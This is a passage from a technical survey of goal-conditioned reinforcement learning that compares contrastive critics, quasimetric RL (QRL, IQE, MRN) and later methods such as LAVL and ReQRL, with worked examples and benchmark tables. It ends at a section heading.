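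The average policy's values can favor a different action from the values of an agent pursuing the goal. Suppose a corridor leads to room X in 10 steps, but half of the recorded trips through it were heading for room Y and turned off. A detour reaches X in 50 steps, and every recorded trip that takes it goes to X. Assume the agent stays in a room once it gets there. At γ = 0.99, the average policy's value for X is 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.45 through the corridor and 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 by the detour, so the critic ranks the detour higher. An agent told to reach X would not turn off towards Y, so its true values are 0.90 through the corridor and 0.61 by the detour. Collecting more data may not help, because once the actor takes the detour to X, an even smaller share of trips through the corridor end at X.

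The method's predecessor doesn't have this problem. In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020) trained a classifier to separate true futures from random ones and turned its output into an occupancy in the same way. They noted that with futures taken from recorded trajectories, experience gathered under one goal could not properly train the classifier for another. C-learning therefore uses temporal-difference learning. It treats the next state s′ as a true future with weight 1 − γ. It treats a random state g as a random future, but also as a true one with weight γw, where w is the classifier's estimate of p(g | s′,a′)/p(g). The next action a′ comes from the actor conditioned on g, so the classifier describes the policy pursuing g.

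This correctness requires more computation, because C-learning needs a new action for every combination of next state and goal and so cannot reuse a batch's embeddings as efficiently. The 2022 method does not evaluate the commanded policy, which makes its loss simpler and faster to compute.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of the 2022 method that adds a step to filter training examples. For each example, the algorithm compares the probability of the recorded actions given the agent's original goal with their probability if the goal had been the state the agent actually reached. It discards the example if the ratio of the two probabilities differs from 1 by more than ε. With finitely many states and actions and a perfect critic, one round of training with this version can lower the expected return for any goal by at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

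At γ = 0.99 this is 198ε. Returns here are probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out unless ε is below about 0.005. The proof uses the filter to bound the gap between the average policy's values and those of the commanded policy, but the filter seems unlikely to help in the corridor example. The agent was commanded to go to Y on its trips there, so those trips pass the filter and the corridor still looks worse than the detour. In experiments the filter sometimes hurt performance, and Eysenbach and colleagues left it out of their main results.

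### The 2022 experiments

The online tests used simulated robot arms that had to reach for a point, push an object or move a block between bins. They also used a four-legged "ant" in a U-shaped maze and a point moving through a spiral maze. The agents received no rewards or demonstrations. Eysenbach and colleagues compared their method with an actor-critic algorithm that uses hindsight relabelling, with imitation of relabelled trajectories, and with a model that estimates the occupancy directly as a probability density.

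When the agents observed positions and speeds, most methods solved the reaching task. The contrastive agent did best on both pushing tasks and was the only one to solve the block task. The density model did best in the ant maze, where the goal is only a pair of coordinates. Eysenbach and colleagues then varied the number of goal coordinates from one to seven on a pushing task, and the contrastive method outperformed the density model when there were four or more. This fits the derivation, since a classifier doesn't have to model p(g), which becomes harder to model as goals get more complicated.

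With images for both observations and goals, the contrastive agent beat the alternatives on the three harder tasks. On one pushing task and on the block task it succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts, while the others made no progress. Adding image-specific training methods to the relabelling baseline helped on some tasks but never closed the gap. When the camera moved with the robot's hand, so that a wall hid the object at first, the agent still pushed it to the goal in about 35% of attempts, against 75% with a fixed camera. (The 75% is hard to square with the figure of under 50% in the main comparison.)

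These tests mostly measure how quickly an agent learns, and none uses goals withheld from training. One small experiment shows how fragile the image encoders could be. An agent trained to push a black object on a white table succeeded in 78% of attempts. It succeeded in 73% when the object was red, but in none when the table was yellow.

The embeddings captured more than visual similarity. In a maze of nine rooms, Eysenbach and colleagues fitted a linear function of φ(s,a) to predict the length of the shortest path to the goal. The error was lower than with features from the relabelling baseline or an untrained network. In the spiral maze, however, a t-SNE plot showed the maze's structure in the baseline's embeddings too, so map-like embeddings are not unique to contrastive training. Both results concern the state encoder and provide little evidence about ψ(g).

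For offline learning, Eysenbach and colleagues added a term that keeps the actor close to the dataset's actions. They also trained two or five critics and used the lowest of their scores for each action. The table gives scores out of 100 on a standard set of ant mazes. IQL is a temporal-difference method that doesn't relabel goals.

| Maze and dataset | Imitation with relabelling | IQL | Contrastive, 2 critics | Contrastive, 5 critics |
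|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 65.4 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 79.8 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 60.9 | 62.2 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| Medium, play | 58.1 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 72.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 67.3 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 71.5 |
| Large, play | 32.4 | 39.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Large, diverse | 36.9 | 47.5 | 49.3 | 54.1 |

The comparison with imitation is more informative than the one with IQL, because contrastive RL and imitation train on the same relabelled data but only contrastive RL has a critic. The critic adds between 4 and 17 points. Contrastive RL's lead over IQL is within the noise on the medium mazes and, since IQL lacks relabelling, doesn't show that temporal-difference learning is unnecessary.

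Eysenbach and colleagues also compared the new loss with C-learning in the online setting. C-learning did better on three tasks and worse on others, and adding the two losses was consistently among the best options. The remedy for the average-policy problem was therefore not consistently better or worse in practice. The two methods also differ in how they learn, so the cause of any one result is unclear.

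### Inner product or distance

Choosing among such variants takes many training runs. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) introduced JaxGCRL, a benchmark of eight simulated robot environments that speeds up these runs by keeping the physics, replay buffer and learning on one graphics processor. Training for ten million steps takes about ten minutes, up to 22 times faster than with the 2022 code. In runs of 50 million steps, contrastive learning beat standard algorithms, both with and without relabelling, in most environments, though its success rates in the hardest ones were low.

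Their default version makes two changes to the critic. The score is the negative Euclidean distance, −‖φ(s,a) − ψ(g)‖, instead of an inner product. (Their text describes a negative distance, but their formula omits the minus sign, which taken literally would train the critic to push true futures away.) The loss is InfoNCE, which trains the critic to pick out the true future from a batch of candidates, given a state and an action. The 2022 loss trained it to judge whether each candidate was a true future.

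InfoNCE depends only on differences between the candidates' scores, so adding the same amount to all of them does not change the loss. The best score is therefore log[p(g | s,a)/p(g)] minus an arbitrary amount that may depend on s and a. If that amount differs between actions, the actor may prefer the wrong action. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried this loss in 2022, with an added penalty that keeps the amount roughly constant. Bortkiewicz and colleagues kept the penalty.

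With a free constant, the distance at the goal no longer has to be zero, the requirement that kept Schaul and colleagues' distance-based network from fitting the cycle. It can take any value, as long as the distance grows by log 2 with each additional step to the goal. Embeddings with two entries are enough. If ψ(A), ψ(B) and ψ(C) are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of √7 × log 2 ≈ 1.83, φ(A) can be placed on the circle through them so that it is log 2 from ψ(A), twice as far from ψ(B) and three times as far from ψ(C). Rotating φ(A) by a third of a turn around the circle gives φ(B), and repeating the rotation gives φ(C).

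The choice of score also affects how meaningful the distances between embeddings are. With an inner product, doubling one entry of every φ and halving the same entry of every ψ leaves all scores unchanged but moves the goal vectors relative to each other, so the distance between ψ(A) and ψ(B) is partly arbitrary. With a Euclidean score, the changes that leave all scores the same are mainly rotations and shifts of all the embeddings together, which preserve these distances. A Euclidean score still doesn't make the critic a quasimetric, which requires combining the embeddings differently.

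In JaxGCRL, Euclidean distance generally gave the best results, especially for how long the agent stayed near its goal. In runs of 300 million steps with the InfoNCE loss, it led by a wide margin on three tasks that involve moving the robot itself. The inner product did best when the ant had to push a ball. The original yes-or-no loss was among the least effective of the ten losses tested, but all ten used Euclidean distance, so the ranking doesn't cover the original combination of that loss with the inner product.

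### Very deep networks

The critics and actors in this field usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used the Euclidean critic with InfoNCE and made the actor and both encoders much deeper. To keep training stable, they added residual connections, normalized the activations in each layer, and used a smooth activation function. They measured performance by the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

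| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11 | 286 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The improvements are large, but the largest ratios (over 1,000 times in the last row) come from dividing by scores close to zero. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, while with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, the 256-layer agent learned to vault over the wall. Wang and colleagues went up to 1,024 layers in the encoders, and performance was still rising. They limited the actor to 512 layers because its loss exploded at greater depth. Training took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for four layers.

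Part of the gain from depth comes from better embeddings. In a maze where the ant has to start by moving away from its goal, the 4-layer critic gave high scores to positions that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer critic's scores followed the route through the maze. Deeper networks also explore better. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by training a deep and a shallow agent on data collected by a third. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when it was shallow. The actor's depth also matters, and in one ant maze increasing it helped more than making the critic deeper.

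Greater network depth did not help the temporal-difference methods tested, and it mostly didn't help in offline training. On two of three offline datasets, the contrastive agent's performance fell sharply as depth increased from 4 to 64 layers.

Their most relevant test concerns new state-goal pairs. Contrastive training has a weakness here. If a state and a goal never occur in the same trajectory, the critic only ever sees the goal as a random future for that state, and the best score on the data is log 0, or minus infinity. With the trajectories A→B and B→C→A from the cycle, training would push the score of C from A lower and lower. C-learning can pass information from B back to A, but the 2022 loss has no such mechanism. Success on unseen pairs therefore depends on the encoders not fitting the data perfectly, so that a good score for one goal carries over to a similar one. (Some later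 methods make the critic a quasimetric so that the triangle inequality can supply the missing score.)

Wang and colleagues trained the ant in the U-shaped maze with goals at most 3 units from its starting point, then tested it on goals 4 to 6 units away, 6 being the maze's full span. With 4-layer networks, the agent reached only the nearest test goal. With 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 it sometimes reached the farthest goal. This suggests some stitching without temporal-difference learning. However, the critic trains on whatever states the agent reaches, so trips that overshot their goals could have supplied some training pairs more than 3 units apart. The actor was also deeper, so the test can't show that the critic's embeddings were responsible for the improvement.

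### Scoring sequences of actions

A single action is often a weak predictor of where an agent will end up. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the state encoder the next H actions instead of one, so the score becomes φ(s,a₁,…,a_H)·ψ(g). The loss and the way future states are sampled stay the same. The actor also outputs H actions, and by default the agent carries out all of them before querying the actor again.

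With H = 3, the average success rate was 93% higher than with the single-action version across 11 JaxGCRL environments. Offline, it was 32% higher across 18 tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. The table shows average success rates by group, with a goal-conditioned version of IQL for comparison. "Noisy" data come from a robot with random noise added to its actions.

| Offline task group | One action | Three actions | Goal-conditioned IQL |
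|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, clean data | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| Cubes, noisy data | 24 | 26 | 31 |
| Puzzles, clean data | 29 | 28 | 37 |
| Puzzles, noisy data | 9 | 34 | 40 |
| Scene with several objects | 24 | 44 | 38 |
| Ant mazes, exploratory data | 8 | 9 | 7 |

Nearly all of the offline gain comes from the noisy puzzles and the scenes, and performance fell on some tasks (from 86% to 74% on moving a single cube with noisy data). The IQL figures come from the benchmark's paper, which used different training settings, so small differences from them mean little. Contrastive learning is still behind on the puzzles.

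Korniak and colleagues attribute the gain to a sequence of actions containing more information than a single action about which goal the agent was pursuing. They tested this by measuring how often the critic picked the right future from a batch. Compared with using the state alone, adding one action improved accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, and adding a sequence of 30 improved it by about 9.5. These gains are small, but they matter because the actor compares actions within a single state.

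Another way to see the same effect is that action sequences partly fix the average-policy problem. In the corridor, if the sequence is long enough to include the turn towards X or Y, the critic no longer has to average over trips to both rooms. It still predicts the average policy's future, but only from the end of the sequence onwards. This interpretation would also fit the larger gains on noisy data, where a single recorded action is a poor guide to what the agent was trying to do.

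Korniak and colleagues tested whether the benefit comes only from carrying out several actions in a row. They trained a second encoder, φ′(s,a), to reproduce the five-action critic's scores from the first action alone. An agent that used φ′ and chose one action at a time outperformed the ordinary contrastive agent by about 30% to 100% on three noisy datasets, and they conclude that the sequences improved the critic's representations. However, they deliberately biased the training of φ′ towards the highest scores, so an action's score reflects its better continuations rather than the average one. That alone would bring the critic's scores closer to those for a policy aimed at reaching the goal, and could account for some of the gain.

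In the online setting, the benefit does depend on carrying out the whole sequence. An agent that queried the actor at every step did worse than the single-action version. In the hardest ant maze, a 2-layer network that scored three-action sequences matched a 16-layer network that scored single actions.

Lengthening the action sequences eventually lowers the agent's success rate. On one noisy dataset, the critic's accuracy on new data kept rising up to H = 30, but the success rate peaked at about 72% with H = 5 and was close to zero at H = 30. Training a five-action encoder to reproduce the 30-action critic's scores raised the success rate to about 50%. The 30-action critic had therefore learned something useful about how to reach the goals, but the actor could not find good actions among sequences of that length.

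## Quasimetric reinforcement learning

Contrastive training learns scores for the policy that collected the data, and it can't infer a score for a state and goal that never appear in the same trajectory. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* addresses both problems with quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL). Its critic outputs a distance d(s,g) that always obeys the triangle inequality, and training aims to make this distance match that of the best route to each goal, even if no single trajectory follows that route. QRL embeds states and goals with the same network, so ψ(g) = φ(g), but the distance still depends on direction because the function that compares the two embeddings isn't symmetric.

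### Costs and quasimetrics

Suppose each step has a cost of zero or more, and let d*(s,g) be the lowest total cost of getting from s to g. Like step counts, these optimal costs obey the triangle inequality. The QRL paper also proves the converse, that every quasimetric on a set of states gives the optimal costs of some environment. (Its definition is slightly looser than the one given earlier, since it lets two different states be at distance zero.)

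The proof constructs an environment in which the agent can jump from any state s to any other state s′ at a cost of d(s,s′). Jumping directly to the goal g has cost d(s,g), and by the triangle inequality no series of jumps has a lower total cost, so the optimal cost is d(s,g).

A critic restricted to quasimetrics can therefore still represent the correct values in every environment. Any stricter limit would exclude the correct values in some environment, so using one would require prior knowledge of the environment. This structure is absent when the agent has one fixed goal, because the optimal values can then be any function of the state.

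### Pushing states apart

QRL trains on recorded steps, each from a state s to a next state s′ at a known cost c, which is usually 1. Among all quasimetrics d, it looks for the one that solves

maximize the average of d(s,g) over random states and goals, subject to d(s,s′) ≤ c for every recorded step.

Under these constraints, d(s,g) can't exceed the cost of the cheapest route from s to g made of recorded steps. By the triangle inequality, d(s,g) is at most the sum of the distances along any such route, and the constraint keeps each of these distances at or below the cost of its step. The true shortest-path costs d* are a quasimetric that satisfies the constraints and reaches this upper limit for every pair at once, so maximizing the average distance gives d*. The QRL paper compares this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain determines how far apart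 they can get.

In the one-way cycle A→B→C→A, the constraints are d(A,B) ≤ 1, d(B,C) ≤ 1 and d(C,A) ≤ 1. The triangle inequality then limits d(A,C), d(B,A) and d(C,B) to 2. Maximization raises all six distances to their limits, which reproduces the table of steps. With a symmetric distance, d(A,C) would equal d(C,A), which is at most 1. All six distances would then be 1, and the critic could not distinguish one-step from two-step trips.

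The same calculation works if the data consist of the two trajectories A→B and B→C→A. No trajectory goes from A to C, but QRL gets the correct distance of 2 from the steps A→B and B→C. If the data had no step from C to A, though, nothing would limit d(C,A), and maximization would raise it indefinitely. An unbounded distance is correct if C is a dead end, but not if the step exists and is missing from the data. In practice, the network may still generalize from similar steps elsewhere.

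QRL builds the triangle inequality into the network, which leaves only one constraint per recorded step. Imposing the inequality through separate constraints would take a huge number of them, because it has to hold for every combination of state, next state and goal.

The implementation relaxes the constraints and penalizes the average squared amount by which d(s,s′) exceeds c. The penalty's weight grows while this average is above ε² and shrinks while it is below. The implementation also gives less weight to distances that are already large, because otherwise the network's parameters keep growing and training slows down. This reweighting does not change the solution of the exact problem, because d* is the largest distance the constraints allow for each pair separately.

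A further theorem covers networks that approximate quasimetrics and may exceed each step's cost by up to ε. The excess adds up along a route, so distances can be too large by a factor of up to 1 + ε. This would not change the ranking of actions if the factor were the same for all of them. The theorem guarantees that d(s,g) is within √ε of (1 + ε)·d*(s,g), except on a share of pairs that is at most √ε times the average distance. The experiments use ε = 0.25, so the bound on this share is half the average distance. Once the average distance is two steps or more, the bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing, so the evidence for the settings used in practice has to come from experiments.

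To choose actions, QRL trains a second network, T, to predict the next state's embedding from φ(s) and the action a. The prediction T(φ(s),a) serves as the state-action embedding φ(s,a). If the learned distance between the predicted and actual next embeddings is at most δ in both directions, then by the triangle inequality their distances to any goal differ by at most δ. Accurate one-step predictions are therefore enough to compare actions, however far away the goal is. The actor learns to choose actions that minimize the distance from T(φ(s),a) to φ(g).

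### Interval quasimetric embeddings

QRL needs a function that compares two embeddings and obeys the triangle inequality whatever the encoder produces. It uses the interval quasimetric embedding (IQE) that Wang and Isola (2022), in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, proposed. An IQE splits each embedding into k groups of l entries. If u is the state's embedding and v the goal's, entry j of group i defines an interval on the number line from u_ij up to v_ij, or an empty one if v_ij is lower. The group's distance is the total length that its intervals cover, counting overlaps once:

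dᵢ(u,v) = length of the union of [u_ij, max(u_ij, v_ij)] over j = 1, …, l.

For example, with u = (0, 1) and v = (2, 4), the intervals [0, 2] and [1, 4] together cover a length of 4, which is the distance from u to v. The distance from v to u is 0 because both entries decrease. Adding another group whose entries decrease from u to v makes the distance from v to u positive.

The triangle inequality holds because going from u to v through a third embedding w covers at least as much of the line as going directly. If v_ij is higher than u_ij, every point between them is covered either by the first leg, from u_ij up to w_ij, or by the second, from w_ij up to v_ij.

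The simplest way to combine the groups is to add up their distances. QRL instead uses a weighted average of the largest and mean group distances, with a learned weight. Both methods preserve the triangle inequality. Wang and Isola proved that the weighted average can match any quasimetric on a finite set of states exactly, and any continuous one on a compact space as closely as desired. Their guarantee for the sum is weaker, allowing distances to be off by a factor that grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of states and with how far the environment's structure is from a tree.

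The cycle illustrates the exact version, which puts all the weight on the maximum and uses groups of one entry, so the distance is the largest rise in any entry. The embedding φ(s) is the state's row in the table of steps, with minus signs: φ(A) = (0, −1, −2), φ(B) = (−2, 0, −1) and φ(C) = (−1, −2, 0). From A to C the entries change by −1, −1 and 2, so the distance is 2. From C to A they change by 1, 1 and −2, so the distance is 1. This works for any quasimetric because the goal's own entry rises from −d(s,g) to 0, and the triangle inequality prevents any other entry from rising by more. But this construction needs one entry per state, so the proof does not show that short embeddings are good enough in a large environment.

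### Metric residual networks

The metric residual network (MRN) of *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* adds a symmetric distance to a directional one:

d(x,y) = ‖m(x) − m(y)‖ + maxᵢ [hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)]₊,

where m and h are learned networks and [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each term obeys the triangle inequality, so their sum does too. With enough entries in h, an MRN can approximate any continuous quasimetric on a compact space. The proof sets the symmetric term to zero and uses distances to reference points as the entries of h, much like the rows in the example above.

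The symmetric term is meant to speed up learning. In the paper's robot tests, a critic with only that term learned faster than one with only the directional term, but a critic with both terms did better than either.

Wang and Isola noticed that the original formulation squared the Euclidean length, which breaks the triangle inequality. For three points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from first to last is 4, but the squared distances of the two steps add up to only 2. Removing the square restores the inequality.

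The MRN critic also measures the distance from an embedding of (s,a) to an embedding of (s,g), so the goal's embedding changes as the agent moves, as in a bilinear value network. The distance function obeys the triangle inequality for any three vectors, but the critic's values can still violate it because a route from s through w to g uses different embeddings of g at s and at w.

The MRN critic learned at least as fast as monolithic, bilinear and three other distance-based critics on each of 12 tasks with a simulated robot arm and hand. All the critics used the same actor-critic algorithm and hindsight relabelling.

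Wang and Isola compared the architectures on predicting how many links it takes to get from one web page to another, a task that involves no reinforcement learning. The graph has 685,230 pages, and they trained the networks on 2.5 million pairs of pages with known distances. The first column of results is the squared error in predicting γ^distance with γ = 0.9, in thousandths. The second is the average error, in number of links, for connected pairs.

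| Model | Squared error | Error in links |
|---|---|---|
| IQE, sum | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| IQE, max-mean | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Monolithic network | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| MRN, corrected | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| MRN, original | 10.8 | 2.9 |
| Best symmetric distance | 17.6 | 7.5 |
| Best inner product of two encoders | 48.1 | about 250 billion |

The inner product predicted distances of hundreds of billions of links whether or not a path existed, so it had learned almost nothing. An inner product can represent any table of distances if the vectors have enough dimensions, so this looks more like a failure of training than a limit of the design. Satisfying the triangle inequality doesn't guarantee good results, since the monolithic network beat both versions of the MRN.

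### The 2023 experiments

The QRL paper first tests the method on MountainCar, in which an agent drives a car up a hill. Speed and gravity make the trip up very different from the trip back. The test version divides position and speed into a grid of 160 × 160 states so that the true distances can be computed. All methods learned offline from about 200,000 steps of random driving. The scores in the table are averaged over all starting states, and 100 is the score of a planner with full knowledge of the environment.

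| Method | Top of the hill | Nine other goals |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| QRL with a symmetric distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
| Q-learning with relabelling | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| Q-learning with relabelling and IQE | 96.3 | 85.5 |
| Contrastive RL | 83.9 | 53.8 |
| Contrastive RL with IQE | 83.9 | 72.3 |
| Shortest paths through recorded steps only | 69.2 | 75.9 |

Making the distance symmetric lowered QRL's score by 12 points on the nine varied goals and did not change it on the hilltop. Q-learning, a standard temporal-difference method, did as well as QRL when given the IQE architecture, although it learned more slowly and its values were less accurate in detail. On this problem, most of QRL's advantage over ordinary Q-learning therefore came from the architecture.

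The last row shows how an exact planner performs using only the steps in the dataset. QRL beat it by 27 points on the hilltop goal and 10 on the other goals, so its networks must have generalized to steps missing from the data. Ordinary Q-learning also beat the planner on the hilltop goal, so this generalization isn't unique to quasimetrics.

In a set of two-dimensional mazes, again offline, QRL averaged 163 and contrastive RL 151 for random goals, where 100 is the score of a hand-written controller. The gap was larger for one fixed goal per maze (142 against 62). The agents that collected the data were not trying to reach that goal, so the average policy's values should mislead the most in this case. Even so, contrastive RL scored higher than QRL for the fixed goal in the smallest maze (95 against 72).

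The online tests used a simulated robot arm. QRL matched contrastive RL's final performance with 4.9 times fewer samples when pushing an object and 2.7 times fewer when sliding one. The other methods, including temporal-difference learning with an IQE or MRN critic, did not learn these two tasks.

That last result conflicts with the success of MRNs on similar tasks. According to the QRL paper, it arises because temporal-difference learning with continuous actions has to estimate the current actor's values during training. These values need not form a quasimetric, so a critic that can only output quasimetrics may be unable to represent them. But the comparison also withheld the reward function from the relabelling step and counted a goal as reached only when the state matched it exactly. This makes successes rarer and could account for part of the difference.

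### What random transitions do to the objective

The recovery proof assumes that an action in a given state always has the same outcome. Suppose a door leads to the goal but opens on only one in ten tries, while a detour always takes five steps. The door takes ten steps on average, so the detour is better. But the dataset contains a step straight from the door to the goal, so QRL's constraint limits that distance to at most 1. The agent would keep trying the door, because the objective treats a lucky outcome as one the agent can choose.

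Images can have a similar effect even when the environment itself is predictable, because two different states may look the same. QRL still learned quickly from images in the robot tests, so mild violations of the assumption need not be harmful. (The case after this one is a distance that remains valid under random transitions.)

### Results on current benchmarks

OGBench is a set of offline goal-reaching tasks that includes mazes and object manipulation. Its maze datasets come in a "navigate" version, with long trips to random goals, and a "stitch" version, with short trips that the agent has to combine. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) compared QRL with other methods on 22 of these datasets. In the table of success rates below, GCIVL is a temporal-difference method with a monolithic critic, HIQL is GCIVL with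 a second policy that picks intermediate goals, and LAVL is the paper's own method.

| Task | GCIVL | Contrastive | QRL | HIQL | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95 |
| Ant, large maze, navigate | 16 | 83 | 75 | 91 | 93 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 82 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 80 |
| Moving one cube | 53 | 19 | 5 | 15 | 83 |
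| Scene with several objects | 42 | 19 | 5 | 38 | 88 |

When the agent was a simple point, QRL could combine short trips in the giant maze, where the other non-hierarchical methods failed. With an ant or humanoid body, QRL failed in that maze too. It had almost no success at handling objects, a task on which ordinary temporal-difference learning did reasonably well.

Kang and colleagues swapped parts between methods to find the source of QRL's advantage. In an ant maze, GCIVL's monolithic critic gave high values to states near the goal but on the other side of a wall, while QRL's critic did not. Giving GCIVL the IQE architecture reduced this error, and giving QRL a monolithic network made its training fail. They conclude that QRL's advantage comes from its architecture, not its objective.

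The second swap is weak evidence for that conclusion. Without the triangle inequality, nothing limits the distance between states that aren't neighbours, so QRL's objective cannot work with a monolithic network. Kang and colleagues also found that GCIVL with IQE did worse in mazes than QRL with IQE, which suggests that the objective helps there. The evidence against the objective is stronger on object manipulation, where QRL failed with both architectures and GCIVL worked with both, though somewhat less well with IQE.

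### Latent representation alignment

LAVL keeps temporal-difference learning and replaces the quasimetric with an ordinary distance between two encoders:

V(s,g) = −‖φ(s) − ψ(g)‖.

Kang and colleagues call this a latent alignment network (LAN). The formula resembles older ones: Schaul and colleagues used the same distance as an exponent of γ, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues used it to score state-action pairs. Kang and colleagues' contribution is evidence that the formula works well for offline temporal-difference learning.

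A LAN does not guarantee the triangle inequality, but it comes close. Going from φ(s) to ψ(w), then to φ(w), and then to ψ(g) is a detour in ordinary Euclidean space, so

‖φ(s) − ψ(g)‖ ≤ ‖φ(s) − ψ(w)‖ + ‖φ(w) − ψ(w)‖ + ‖φ(w) − ψ(g)‖.

The middle term is the distance from w to itself. If training makes it zero for every state, the triangle inequality holds exactly, but the distance is then symmetric. This is why Schaul and colleagues' version could not fit the cycle. A LAN can therefore represent one-way travel only by giving some states a positive distance to themselves.

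LAVL also penalizes large differences in value between neighbouring states. Like HIQL, it uses one policy to choose intermediate goals and another to reach them. It had the best or joint-best result on 20 of the 22 datasets. The penalty alone raised its success rate from 35% to 95% in a giant point maze.

To isolate the effect of the architecture, Kang and colleagues replaced the LAN inside LAVL and changed nothing else. In the giant ant maze, IQE, MRN and a symmetric distance with a single encoder all did about as well as the LAN. In the scene with several objects, the LAN succeeded in 88% of attempts and the other three in fewer than 20%. The exact triangle inequality was therefore unnecessary in both cases, and it may have got in the way in the second. Kang and colleagues give the same explanation that the QRL paper gave for avoiding temporal-difference learning, which is that the intermediate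 estimates in such learning need not be quasimetrics. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the symmetric distance is more restrictive than IQE or MRN but did just as well in the maze.

### Geometry from finite-time reachability

*Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) keeps QRL's maximization and its IQE critic but changes the constraints. QRL limits the distance only along recorded steps, so the critic has to extrapolate how it changes in other directions. An earlier variant, EikHiQRL, requires the distance to change at the same rate everywhere, which amounts to assuming that the agent can move equally fast in all directions.

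A car can't slide sideways, but it can turn, drive forward, turn back and reverse, which leaves it facing the same way and slightly to one side. In Yamada and colleagues' simplified model, if each of the four moves lasts time t, the car ends up t² to the side. Halving t halves the duration but quarters the shift, so the average sideways speed goes to zero as the manoeuvre gets shorter. A constraint based on what the car can do in an instant would therefore place no limit on sideways distances.

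Their method, ReQRL, looks k steps ahead. From the data it estimates the set R(s) of displacements that the agent can achieve in k steps, using a linear model of the dynamics. Measuring distance in units of k steps, it then requires

the maximum of −∇d(s,g)·δ over all displacements δ in R(s) to equal 1,

where ∇d is the rate at which the distance changes as s moves. In other words, the best possible k-step motion should bring the goal exactly one unit closer. A second constraint covers walls, whose position ReQRL infers from where the data stop. Near a wall, moving into it must not reduce the distance to the goal.

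Yamada and colleagues re-ran the other methods. GAS, which uses a graph to stitch trajectories together, was one of the two strongest competitors without a quasimetric critic. The table shows success rates.

| Task | QRL | EikHiQRL | ReQRL | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, stitch | 59 | 60 | 81 | 71 |
| Ant, giant maze, navigate | 0 | 56 | 77 | 47 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 41 | 67 | 72 |
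| Ant, large maze, exploratory data | 0 | 9 | 83 | 92 |
| Humanoid, large maze, stitch | 3 | 63 | 89 | 82 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 66 | 79 | 83 |

They also tested a simulated car in the same mazes, and the argument about sideways motion applies directly to a car. In the giant maze with stitch data, ReQRL succeeded in 45% of attempts, GAS in 31% and EikHiQRL in 5%. ReQRL's agents also hit walls less often. In the giant ant maze with stitch data, they spent 4% of the time touching a wall, compared with 16% for QRL's agents.

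The comparison with EikHiQRL is more informative than the one with QRL, because ReQRL and EikHiQRL use the same critic architecture and the same types of policy and low-level value network. ReQRL differs from QRL not only in its constraints but also in its critic, which receives only goal-relevant coordinates that the researchers chose in advance, and in its actor, which outputs waypoints for a second policy that learns from a separate temporal-difference critic. Any of these differences could explain part of the increase from 0% to 67%.

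Scores from the two 2026 papers aren't directly comparable either. For the ant in the giant maze with navigate data, Kang and colleagues report a 14% success rate for QRL, while Yamada and colleagues report 0%. The ReQRL tests also cover only mazes, so they don't show whether better constraints would help with the manipulation tasks on which QRL failed.

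## Contrastive distances that obey the triangle inequality

QRL and the ReQRL method of Yamada and colleagues both assume that an action in a given state always has the same outcome. Contrastive learning estimates probabilities, so it can handle random outcomes, but its scores don't obey the triangle inequality. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) showed that subtracting one contrastive score from another gives a distance that obeys the inequality, even when outcomes are random.

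### How averaging can break the inequality

When outcomes are random, the time from one state to another varies between trips, so a temporal distance has to average over trips in some way. One option is the dynamical distance, which goes back to *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019). *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) defines it as the expected number of steps from s to g, given that the agent visits both in the same episode.

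In a variation on one of Myers and colleagues' worked examples, dynamical distances violate the triangle inequality. From state 1, the agent moves to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. State 2 leads to state 4 in one step, but state 3 takes nine steps to get there. The dynamical distance from 1 to 2 is one step, and so is the distance from 2 to 4. These add up to two steps, but the distance from 1 to 4 is six, the average of two and ten. The sum is too small because the average from 1 to 2 leaves out the half of the trips that go to state 3.

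Including those trips doesn't give a useful distance either. The expected number of steps until the agent first arrives obeys the triangle inequality, but it is infinite whenever the agent might never arrive. In this example, the distance from 1 to 2 would be infinite even though the agent gets there half the time.

### The successor distance

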